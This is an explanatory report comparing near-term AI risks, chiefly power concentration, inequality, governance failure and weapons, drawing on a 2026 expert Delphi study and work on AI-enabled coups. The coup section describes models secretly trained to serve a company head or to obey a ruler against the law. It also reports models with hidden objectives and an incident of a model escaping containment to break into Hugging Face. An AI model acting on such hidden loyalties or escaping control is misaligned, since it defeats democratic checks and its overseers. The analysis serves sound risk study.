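# Which near-term AI risks could make the short-term outcome worst

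## What is being compared: the near term, the four risks and what counts as worst

Near-term AI risks are harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause or worsen within roughly the next five to ten years. People who ask how badly those years could go often name four risks: a few people could gain power that nobody else can check, inequality of income and wealth could grow, states could fail to agree on or enforce rules for AI, and weapons able to kill on a large scale could spread more widely. The question is which of these, or which combination, could make the outcome worst.

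The question has no single obvious answer, partly because the four risks differ in kind. An attack with an engineered virus is an event with a date and a death toll, while inequality builds up over years. The lack of a treaty does harm only when something happens that the treaty would have stopped. The answer also depends on the length of the period and the meaning of "worst", since the most likely harm may not be the largest or the hardest to undo. The risks may also interact. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Bales (2025) argues that several AI harms at once could do more damage than the sum of each alone.

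### The near term

Writers on AI use "near term" in at least three ways. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, defines it by technology, as AI that already exists or that developers are building along a clear path to deployment, with no need for a major research breakthrough. Baum also considers calendar dates, certainty, capability, impact and urgency, but chooses feasibility for the near term because it fits how people in the debate already talk.

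The definition keeps speculation out, but its "near-term" and "long-term" labels don't always match actual dates. The United States plans to fly its B-52 bombers through the 2050s, and if one of them carried today's algorithms until then, those algorithms would still count as near-term AI. An AI with human-level general intelligence would count as long-term even if it arrived next year.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the five years from September 2025 to September 2030. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. The researchers wanted a period near enough for experts to draw on observable trends, but long enough to allow for a jump in what AI can do. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, allows more time in Windows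 on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He says the year in his title could as well be 2035 or 2040, and he concentrates on the next five to ten years because uncertainty about AI grows so fast beyond that.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubt that the label "near term" is much use, since it folds four separate dimensions into one. That is a reasonable complaint about research agendas, but comparing risks requires some time window. Dates define that window better than technology does, because elections, labour markets and treaties run on the calendar. This report therefore uses "near term" to mean roughly the next five to ten years, and states each study's own horizon beside its numbers. The length of the window affects the comparison, because a slow harm such as inequality can grow more in ten years than in five. Bales's argument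 concerns "the coming decades", which is longer than either.

### The four risks and some hard cases

The definitions are short:

- Power concentration: a small group gains control over decisions that many people could previously check.
- Economic inequality: people have unequal income and wealth, within a country or between countries.
- Weak international governance: states lack rules that they have agreed, can verify and will enforce.
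- Weapons proliferation: the ability to cause mass harm spreads to more states, groups or individuals.

Power concentration and inequality are the two risks people most easily confuse. In a rich country, a few families could own most of the wealth while voters can still remove the government and courts can still overrule it. Inequality there is high, but power concentration is low. Barak, on Windows on Theory, doubts that an extreme version could last, because the government would have to respond if AI caused economic pain for most voters while democracy survived. An autocracy could instead have nearly equal incomes and a ruler nobody can remove, in which case a policy that fixed inequality would not help the people who live there.

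World figures offer rough support for this. Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought notes in *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that global income inequality is falling, while almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Good news about income can therefore coexist with bad news about power, but these figures don't prove that money and power are moving in opposite directions, because the election figure is a level, not a trend.

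A trickier case comes from an interview with Hadshar by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In it, people are getting rich, elections carry on, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Behind the scenes, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else hears and believes. The test for power concentration is whether anyone outside the group can still check its decisions, so this case counts even though voting continues and most people are better off.

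Studies do not always divide the risks into the same categories. The Delphi category that Saeri and colleagues shorten to "power centralization" is called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" in full, and inequality and unemployment have a separate category. An expert who rated power centralization as severe may have been thinking about money as much as control.

Weapons can proliferate without ever being used, because the definition concerns ability. Suppose fifty groups acquire a dangerous pathogen that they could not have made without help from AI, and none of them ever releases it on purpose. This still counts as proliferation, and it raises the danger because stored pathogens can leak by accident. Bales points out that they have leaked even from highly secure facilities. But having the information to make a weapon is not the same as having the weapon. Barak stresses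 that an attacker with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needs materials, manufacturing and a means of distribution, all without detection, and that such attacks are very rare, whereas cyberattacks are commonplace. The Delphi study puts both kinds of attack in one category, together with autonomous weapons, so its figures for "weapons" cover much more than pathogens.

Suppose two rival states sign a treaty to stop training more powerful AI models, but neither can tell whether the other is complying. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) write that an international norm requires a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor them, and political means to punish violations credibly. Signing a treaty provides at most the first two. Monitoring looks especially hard for AI. Barak warns that inspectors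 may struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and that a developer might disguise training as the ordinary use of a finished model. A treaty like this belongs under weak governance because a government that suspects cheating has a reason to cheat too.

### Risks and risk factors

Weak international governance differs from the other three risks because it does damage mainly by letting other harms grow. For example, the expected harm from a biological attack is the chance that someone attempts it, times the chance that nobody stops it, times the damage it then does. Governance is not a separate factor in this product, but better governance can lower any of the three. If the chance of an attempt were zero, the expected harm would be zero however badly states cooperated.

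States shut out of rule-making seem to be wronged even if no disaster follows, but this is a complaint about who holds power. Double counting is a more practical problem. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate "governance failure" as a separate risk alongside weapons and the others, but they also describe it as one of the conditions that put cautious developers at a competitive disadvantage. If a badly regulated model helped someone carry out a massacre, the deaths could be counted under both governance failure and weapons.

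In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks from existential risk factors. An existential risk threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the plainest example, but an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopian dictatorship would also qualify. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes an existential risk factor as a situation or event that may not threaten this potential directly but makes such a catastrophe more probable or weakens our ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity could well survive but which might push governments to use weapons of mass destruction or pay for the development of worse ones.

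Most of what could go wrong in five to ten years falls below Ord's threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, which covers harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. The Delphi threshold is lower still. Harms that meet it include more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and civilisation-scale damage to rights or democracy. Ord's distinction still applies at these lower levels, where the broader term is "aggravating factor", meaning a condition that makes another harm larger, more likely or harder to recover from.

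The same risk can fall on either side of the distinction, depending on how far it goes. A government that escapes scrutiny for a few years may do most of its damage indirectly, by ignoring warnings about something else. But Ord lists a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove as an existential catastrophe. Inequality can also hurt people directly, through poverty, and aggravate other harms by making politics more volatile.

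### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe sort risks by how the harm comes about. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, most clearly when they act with malice, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, the bad user or the faulty machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, in which a technology changes people's circumstances so that even the competent and well-meaning come under pressure to make dangerous choices.

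Their illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, Europe's railways contributed to the war because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could create a similar pressure in nuclear deterrence. If it let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost the ability to strike back.

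The circumstances in which a technology is developed also affect how it behaves, so what looks like a technical accident can have commercial causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

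As a rough test, a risk is structural if one person behaving better would not remove it. By that test, economic inequality is largely structural. A firm can replace staff with software without breaking a law or making a mistake, and if it held back, a competitor might not. Weapons proliferation is closest to misuse, although a laboratory leak is an accident and an arms race is structural. Power concentration could come from a deliberate seizure or from gradual changes that nobody planned. Weak governance between states is itself part of the structure because, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe note, no legitimate authority can impose a solution on governments.

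*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says that structural risks overlap with misuse and accidents, and cautions that a category based on how important the structural causes are would have vague boundaries. The distinction is still useful for choosing remedies, because catching a wrongdoer or fixing a faulty system will do little about a risk that neither of them created.

### Three measures of "worst"

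A risk can be worst because it is the most probable, because it would do the most damage, or because it would be the hardest to recover from. A classification by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, divides the size of a disaster into how many people it affects and how severely it affects each of them. Risk managers commonly multiply probability by size and rank risks by the result. This calculation can easily leave out the difficulty of recovery, and a near-term window makes the omission worse because it excludes any harm after the window closes. This matters most for lock-in, a bad arrangement that has become very hard to reverse.

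Here are two invented risks to one country. An AI-driven slump has a 20% chance and would cost $200 billion a year for three years, after which the economy would recover. A seizure of power by a small group has a 5% chance and would cost $100 billion a year for as long as the group stays in control. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that both would begin immediately and measures every kind of harm in money.

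| Measure | Slump | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 5% |
| Loss in the first five years | $600 billion | $500 billion |
| Probability × five-year loss | $120 billion | $25 billion |
| Loss over fifty years, if the group stays | $600 billion | $5 trillion |
| Probability × fifty-year loss | $120 billion | $250 billion |

Over five years, the slump is worse on every measure. Over fifty years, the slump is still more probable, but the seizure of power has the larger loss and the larger expected loss. The expected losses are equal at 24 years, when the seizure's expected loss of $5 billion a year (5% of $100 billion) adds up to the slump's $120 billion. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how long the group could hold on to power, which a five-year forecast hardly covers.

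Measuring every harm in money also hides disagreements about how much different harms matter. The Delphi severity scale puts more than 1 million deaths and "authoritarian lock-in" at the same top level, and Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths. Two people could agree on every probability and consequence and still disagree about which risk is worst, because they disagree about how bad it is to lose freedom.

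## How experts rank the risks up to 2030

Surveys of AI experts usually ask how dangerous AI is overall, and few ask them to compare different risks. Saeri and colleagues did so in a June 2026 Delphi study, in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 risks. Those who rated weapons and cyberattacks gave them about a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030, and those who rated power centralization gave it an only slightly lower chance. But these estimates are weaker evidence for a ranking than they first appear, and they depend heavily on what counted as a catastrophe.

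### How the study worked

A Delphi study is meant to keep the benefits of group discussion without the pressure to agree with the most senior or confident members. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds. In September 2025, the experts gave their first estimates and could explain them in writing. In October, they saw charts of the whole panel's estimates and the anonymous written reasons, and could revise their answers. The researchers repeated the exercise in November, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds.

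After reading other people's reasons, the experts still differed sharply over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. Reading those reasons can clear up disagreements that come from misunderstanding a definition, but it need not produce agreement about the future.

Panelists needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through a colleague's referral, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through targeted outreach or signed up through a public form. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may well be more worried than those who don't.

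The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers sorted most of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. Each expert rated severity only in the categories they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm, so an expert who put 20 points on the top level was giving a 20% chance of catastrophe. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

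| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
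| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, instructed experts to rate each risk at the highest level reached by any kind of harm it could cause.

The experts rated each risk in two cases. "Business as usual" assumes organisations and governments add no new measures aimed at AI. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared a spending figure would anchor the experts' answers. As a result, some experts may have pictured binding regulation and others a voluntary code.

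### The estimates

This table shows the average estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030 for the risk categories most closely related to power, inequality, governance and weapons.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
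| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Governance failure | 155 | 14% | 5 to 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | more than 11% | 11% |

"Competitive dynamics" means developers or states releasing unsafe systems in a race to stay ahead. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI for attacks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what an AI system can do, whether through misuse, an accident or the system pursuing goals nobody intended. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong in both of the last two categories.

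The 14% for governance failure comes from the trade outlet PPC Land, and it matches the lower end of the 14–17% range that Saeri and colleagues give for governance failure and competitive dynamics together. With mitigations, the figure for governance failure must be between 5% and 10%, because only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, governance failure was not among them, and none fell below 5%. Inequality's business-as-usual figure must be higher than its 11% with mitigations, because the panel expected mitigations to reduce the harm from every risk. It is probably below about 20%, since the largest falls that Saeri and colleagues list were between 8 and 10 percentage points.

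Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They put environmental harm from data centres and hardware at 17%, according to PPC Land, although only 34 experts rated it, and false information at 12.8%. Saeri and colleagues nevertheless included false information in their five most severe risks and left environmental harm out, because they ranked risks by average severity on the five-point scale. The top five all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. A risk can rank high on this measure if it is very likely to cause serious harm that falls short of catastrophe.

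Experts' estimates of the risks move closer together if governments and companies make a reasonable effort to mitigate them. The estimate for competitive dynamics falls by more than half, and the one for power centralization by about two-fifths. Weapons, dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, power centralization and inequality all end up at 11% or 12%. Inequality is one of the five most persistent risks after mitigation, though it is not among the five most severe under business as usual.

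Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why some risks fell further than others: experts may have thought them easier to reduce, work on them may already have begun, or the risks with higher starting figures may have had further to fall. The last reason can't explain why racing fell further than power centralization, because racing started lower. One panellist called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", arguing that the organisations building AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that such problems may call for competition policy and labour protections, since safeguards built into a model would do little about them.

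The researchers also asked all 272 experts to pick up to three risks that worried them most, whatever their field. If everyone had chosen three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%, disinformation with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6% each. The question measures worry rather than probability, but the results suggest that the specialists' ratings are not the only reason weapons and power centralization ranked high.

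### How much of the order is real

The 95% intervals come from bootstrapping, in which researchers draw many random samples from the answers they already have and see how much the average varies. There can be a real difference between two averages even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for weapons and power each extend about 6 points either side of the average. If the two groups of experts were separate, the averages would have to differ by about 9 points (the square root of 6² + 6², rounded up) before chance became an unlikely explanation, but they differ by 3.

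The same rough test doesn't resolve the order of dangerous capabilities, weapons, power and competitive dynamics. The largest gap among them, 4.9 points between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, is smaller than the roughly 7 points needed. Dangerous capabilities does rank above false information, and so does weapons, but only just. Some experts rated more than one of these risks, so comparing each person's own answers could settle more than this calculation. Governance failure, at 14%, is slightly below the interval for weapons, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one.

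These intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They would not reveal a mistake that the whole panel shared. The average also doesn't show whether the experts agreed. If 64 of the 80 people who rated power centralization had given a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other 16 had given 70%, the average would be 18%, a figure nobody believed. Saeri and colleagues report more disagreement about power and dangerous capabilities than about risks such as cybercrime, where experts can draw on some past evidence.

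The ranking also depends partly on who rated each risk. If specialists in weapons are naturally more pessimistic than specialists in inequality, weapons will look worse for that reason alone. Specialists may also be especially worried about the problem they chose to study. The panel's geography matters too, particularly for inequality between countries. Of the experts whose region was recorded, 79% were from North America or Europe, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa.

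### What the numbers mix together

Because the power category also covers unfairly shared benefits, part of its 18% may reflect inequality, but subtracting one figure from the other would not show how much. "Governance failure" is also a poor match for weak international governance. Its definition covers regulation and oversight that fail to keep up with AI, which could happen in a single country with no foreign rivals. The panel did not estimate what would happen if states failed to agree on, verify or enforce common rules.

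A larger problem is that the threshold for a catastrophe covers very different events. A cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if it cost $100 billion, yet Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the one-in-five estimate as a chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing "mass harm that could kill millions". The experts gave no separate estimate for deaths, and two who both answered 20% could have had different events in mind.

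Equating $100 billion with 1 million deaths values each life at $100,000. Most people would surely rather lose the money. The financial threshold is also fairly easy to reach over five years, because the question did not require the harm to happen in one event. If AI cost 2 million people a year's pay of $50,000 each, they would lose $100 billion in total. That would be terrible for those workers, but it is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output.

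Experts may have interpreted the scale differently because it describes the top level of financial loss as "economic collapse to global economic collapse", which sounds far worse than a $100 billion loss. Someone who went by the words would have given a lower probability than someone who went by the number. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so no level covers a loss of $50 billion.

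The scale is stricter for power. An authoritarian takeover counts as severe, one level below catastrophic, and only lock-in or a global collapse of democracy counts as catastrophic. A coup that ended free elections in one large country for three years might therefore fall outside the 18%, while an inequality-related loss of $100 billion would be included in the figure for inequality. For anyone who considers a takeover worse than such a loss, these estimates are likely to understate the importance of power relative to inequality. Some experts may have counted financial losses under power as well, which could partly offset this effect.

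The experts also did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and it cannot be calculated from the 24 figures alone. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 85% if they were independent, but 10% if they could only happen all together. The researchers warn against combining the figures because the categories overlap and the events behind them may interact, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

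The estimates also date from the autumn of 2025, and nobody has asked the panel the same questions since. They therefore don't account for an incident in July 2026, noted by Axios, in which an OpenAI model escaped its containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Why forecasters' numbers are so much lower

Forecasting tournaments, in which participants compete or argue over how likely future events are, have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The panel's 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is 60 to 2,100 times as high.

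The two groups estimated different things. In the tournament that Saeri and colleagues use as their example, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, or 800 times the Delphi threshold. Larger disasters are generally rarer, but nobody knows how quickly the probability falls as the death toll from AI rises. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in deaths made an event four times less likely. An 800-fold increase would then make it about 56 times less likely, reducing 21% to a little under 0.4%, which is almost exactly the highest tournament estimate. To reduce it to 0.01%, each tenfold increase would have to make the event about 14 times less likely.

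So the difference in death tolls could explain the whole gap at the upper end of the tournament range and much of it at the lower end. This doesn't count the Delphi panel's other routes to a catastrophe, such as financial losses or the destruction of civil rights.

A closer comparison comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, which has a question on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its financial threshold is twice the Delphi one, but its death threshold is a thousand times lower, so neither definition is stricter on both measures. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's estimates as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is much closer than a gap of 60 or 2,100 times, but it still allows one estimate to be 20% and the other 2%, which would call for quite different policies.

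The difference in definitions therefore seems to explain most of the gap, but probably not all of it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. They chose specialists anyway because generalists may not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a good reason to use the panel to compare risks, but a weaker reason to trust its exact percentages. The tournament figures can't be used to rank power, inequality and weapons, because they are estimates for AI catastrophes of any kind.

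How alarmed to be depends partly on how accurate the experts' percentages are, which is uncertain. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. The comparison makes sense if the percentages are roughly right. But engineers in those industries can draw on decades of records of failures and near misses, whereas Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

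### Which of the two cases the world resembles

The choice of case affects which risk ranks worst. Under business as usual, the estimates for weapons and power are relatively high. With mitigations, inequality is level with power and only a point behind weapons. Two papers from autumn 2026 give some evidence on which case is closer to reality by checking what large companies and the US federal government have written about the same 24 risks.

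*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February 2026. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or mattered, even if it described no response. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% interval from 54% to 70%.

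The companies were not concentrating on the risks that worried experts most. The correlation between a risk's severity and how often companies acknowledged it was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.28, so the data show no clear relationship in either direction. The shares among the 100 largest companies vary widely:

| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
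| Governance failure | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| Power centralization | 0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% |

The researchers consider this pattern consistent with business as usual. The case is less clear for weapons and cyberattacks. Cyberattacks threaten a company's own business, so companies have good reason to discuss them and pay for protection. But a bank that warns its investors about AI-written malware counts towards the 35% even if it has done nothing about pathogens.

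The zero for power centralization is striking but hard to interpret. Company reports mainly describe risks to the company for investors, and a firm that gained power from AI would be unlikely to list this as a risk to itself. Mentioning or omitting a risk in an annual report also does not prove whether a company has acted on it. The sample excludes several developers of the most capable AI systems because their shares are not publicly traded, and these are some of the companies whose precautions matter most.

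On the other side, 71 of the 100 largest companies reported taking at least one measure against AI risks. That is slightly more than the 68 that acknowledged a risk, so at least three companies reported a measure without acknowledging any of the listed risks. The companies rarely gave enough detail for the researchers to match a measure to a risk. These reports also don't show that the world has departed from the business-as-usual scenario, because that scenario includes whatever companies were already doing when the experts answered in 2025.

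*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 US federal documents about AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model classified how thoroughly each document dealt with each risk. The researchers responsible for the classification had chosen the model after comparing several with human experts, but on only six documents. To be rated as having "good coverage" of a risk, a document had to set out clear measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more.

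The documents covered the security and reliability of AI systems, and failures of governance, more often than most social and economic risks. When they mentioned a risk, they usually gave it no more than a few sentences. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it met the standard for good coverage. The collection includes bills that Congress never passed, so it reflects official attention more than rules in force, and it probably makes the federal response look stronger than it is.

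The collection also makes the response look weaker, because it typically leaves out general laws that were not written with AI in mind. Hung and colleagues caution that such laws, along with state measures and private standards, may provide protection that their study would miss. This matters most for power and inequality, because governments usually deal with both through competition, tax and employment law. A country could have a strong antitrust authority and generous unemployment insurance and still appear to be doing almost nothing about these risks.

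However, general laws of this kind already existed when the panel gave its estimates, and the business-as-usual case assumes that existing practice continues. Moving the world towards the second case would take new effort. Neither paper shows much sign of new effort on power, inequality or racing, so the business-as-usual figures seem the better guide for these three risks. Companies and federal agencies have at least begun to pay attention to cyberattacks, so the right figure for weapons and cyberattacks may lie between 12% and 21%. Both papers describe the world in early 2026, and the federal one covers a single country.

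## How AI could concentrate power

In the Delphi study, experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030 if nobody adds new measures. The usual argument for taking this seriously begins with the number of people whose cooperation a ruler or business owner needs today, and asks what would happen if AI did their work instead. It has four premises:

1. People who hold power depend on the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
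2. AI could do much of what those people do.
3. Whoever controls the AI would then face fewer checks.
4. That person or group could make the advantage permanent.

The worst version of the outcome requires all four premises to be true. For example, someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all four together a 24% chance. An unchecked government that eventually falls requires only the first three, which together would have a 34% chance.

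### Why rulers and owners need other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions can't run without human labour. A government needs taxes, so it has a reason to keep its population educated and productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order to fire on people like themselves. Large projects also depend on willing workers. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million, all of whom have to find the work at least tolerable.

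This dependence doesn't guarantee freedom, since most of the world's population lives without free and fair elections. Coups can succeed with very few people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. These plots worked because stronger forces didn't intervene. A ruler can therefore manage with a handful of active supporters, provided that many more people keep working and nobody powerful intervenes.

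Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar puts oil at about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is a healthy democracy and the others are not. One explanation is that Norway already had strong democratic institutions when the money arrived, which would suggest that today's democracies might hold up too. Another is that 30% is too small a share to weaken a democracy, in which case democracies could still be at risk if AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue. Norway has both the stronger institutions and the lower share, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

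### Whether AI could take their place

Money already buys labour, but what employers can do with it is limited because workers have particular skills, refuse some jobs and become hard to coordinate in very large organisations. Someone with enough computing power could copy an AI worker instantly, and the copies would do whatever the owner asked. In a post on Windows on Theory, Barak imagines a government that orders AI tax officials to pursue its political opponents. The government would avoid the risk that human officials leak the order to the press or resign.

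AI may not become capable enough for this soon, or at all. In a survey of AI researchers that Hadshar cites, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all jobs would be automated by 2116. Those two events sound almost the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. But not every abuse of power requires full automation. A government that wants to harass its opponents only needs AI that can replace the officials who might object.

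Developers could also build AI that refuses to help with a power grab. Hadshar recommends work on training systems to obey the law, which would make them harder to misuse this way. Barak doubts that a model's good character can prevent a power grab. A model in a classified setting has very little information about its context, so it may not detect that its task is part of a plot. Armed forces will want systems that behave predictably and rarely refuse. Barak also thinks it would be undemocratic for a company to design a model that leaks state secrets on its own judgement.

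Hadshar and Barak disagree less than they appear to, since a fixed rule against an AI helping to cancel an election is predictable and doesn't require the AI to leak anything. But someone has to write that rule and keep it in place, and the person in charge may be the one with the most to gain from removing it.

### Seizing a state

Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, describes three ways in which a small group could gain control of enough military AI to take over a country:

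- Open loyalty: a head of state gets developers to train government and military AI to obey them personally, even against the law. When they later cancel an election, the systems go on obeying.
- Secret loyalty: the head of an AI company gives its models a hidden instruction to serve that person's interests. Each generation of models helps to build the next and passes the loyalty on, until the armed forces are using them.
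- Hacking: a group with far better cyber capabilities takes over many military systems at once, or disables them.

Exclusive access to the best AI would make plots to seize power easier. If one company were far ahead, the armed forces might have no independent tool good enough to inspect its products, and would have to vet them with the company's own models.

A small automated force might be enough for a coup if the plotters also controlled what everyone else heard, so that the rest of the army assumed the government had already lost. On one account that Hadshar cites, coups are coordination games, in which success depends on stopping other people from organising a response.

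Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but this record will be a much poorer guide if coups stop needing human soldiers. Armed forces also tend to buy new technology slowly. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this worries her more than it reassures her, because a force with little practice in vetting AI might suddenly rush to adopt it to match a rival. She notes that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. In 2025, she cited a Metaculus forecast of a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, but holding a capital city would take far more than one such weapon.

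Secret loyalties may also be hard to hide. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but when Hadshar wrote, the examples were basic and easy to detect. Auditors can test a model in a wide range of situations, study its internal workings or search its training data for signs of tampering. All of these checks require access, which a company with something to hide might not grant.

### Eroding the checks from inside

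AI could let an elected government escape scrutiny without a coup. Barak points out that many laws that restrain governments don't account for what AI can do, such as identifying people from anonymous data or making high-stakes decisions in bulk. He also thinks legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive branch. Suppose an agency uses AI to issue 10,000 decisions a day and a court can hear 20 appeals a day. The court would keep all its legal powers but could review only 0.2% of the decisions.

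Citizens might welcome much about a state run largely by AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that it could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters would struggle to follow the reasoning. The systems that prevent crime could also help a government stop a protest before it began.

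AI could help concentrate power without future breakthroughs. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and identifies features that help authoritarian rule, including merged databases, heavy reliance on automation and gaps in oversight. These features don't correspond neatly to the type of regime, and they don't require especially accurate or advanced AI. This kind of comparison can show what a system makes easier, but not how often governments go on to abuse it.

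In a chapter of the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yardımcı treats the danger as serious but avoidable, and recommends regulation, fact-checking, human oversight and teaching people about AI. These measures are sensible for a government that uses AI carelessly, but they are weaker against one that wants fewer checks on its power, because that government may write the regulations and appoint the overseers. Checking it then depends largely on courts, local governments and news organisations that it doesn't control.

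### Dominance by one company

A few companies already supply most advanced AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Tully and colleagues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together handled 88% of enterprise API usage, the requests that businesses' own software sends to language models. A standard measure of market concentration is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Even if the three companies had equal shares, this market would score about 2,580, and a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines.

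In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) writes that seven large American technology companies (including Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia) and a handful of others control leading AI research, with support from banks, venture capital and government agencies.

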